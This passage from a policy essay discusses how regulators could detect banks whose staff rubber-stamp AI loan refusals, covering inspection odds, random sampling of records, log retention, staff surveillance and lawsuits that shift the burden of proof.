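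The chance of inspection matters at least as much as the maximum fine. Suppose a bank with a turnover of €1 billion refuses 20,000 loans a year. Nominal review saves it about €317,000 in wages. The maximum fine would be €30 million, but an authority might well impose €3 million for a first breach. With a €3 million fine, careful review is cheaper only if the yearly chance of being fined is above about 11 per cent. Few authorities could investigate enough organizations to reach that level without a cheap screening method for choosing which ones to investigate.

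### Access to records and suits by affected people

Records could provide that method. If an inspector drew 200 of the system's recommended refusals at random, a reviewer with Petra's override rate would have only about one chance in a thousand of leaving them all in place. Jonas would leave all 200. That would justify a visit and a test with planted cases, though it wouldn't prove that he works carelessly, because the system might have been right every time. The same sample couldn't distinguish Petra from Emil.

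The inspector must draw the sample herself, because a bank could choose favorable examples. She must also follow each case to the final decision, which the system's logs may not include, so she needs the bank's own files as well. Deployers must normally keep logs for six months, so a complaint that arrives later may come too late for a comparison.

Banks can reasonably object that these files contain private financial information, although an inspector could work with names removed. Staff have a stronger objection, that closer monitoring could make reviewers more timid if managers use the same records to rank them by speed or number of reversals. Polish job centre clerks hesitated to overrule an algorithm they considered useless, and researchers counted electronic surveillance among the influences on them.

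Lawsuits would help where authorities lack the staff or the will to investigate. In American workplaces, women and Black men made gains in management after discrimination suits. But fear of lawsuits also led many employers to set up the procedures that judges later accepted without much scrutiny. More suits over AI oversight could likewise produce more signatures and case notes, unless judges ask what the reviewer did.

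Individual applicants are unlikely to bring many of these suits. A refused loan may cost someone a few hundred euros in higher interest elsewhere, far less than a lawyer and an expert witness would. A consumer organization can spread that cost over thousands of applicants, but it would still need evidence, and the bank can usually afford more experts. This matters because the EU's Court of Justice, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, relies heavily on what the parties submit in scientific disputes.

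Legislators could reduce this imbalance by requiring the organization to prove that its review was real, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. A careful small lender with poor records might lose under that rule, but a short test by an independent body would give it better evidence than case notes. The test would cost a few thousand euros if the earlier estimates are roughly right.
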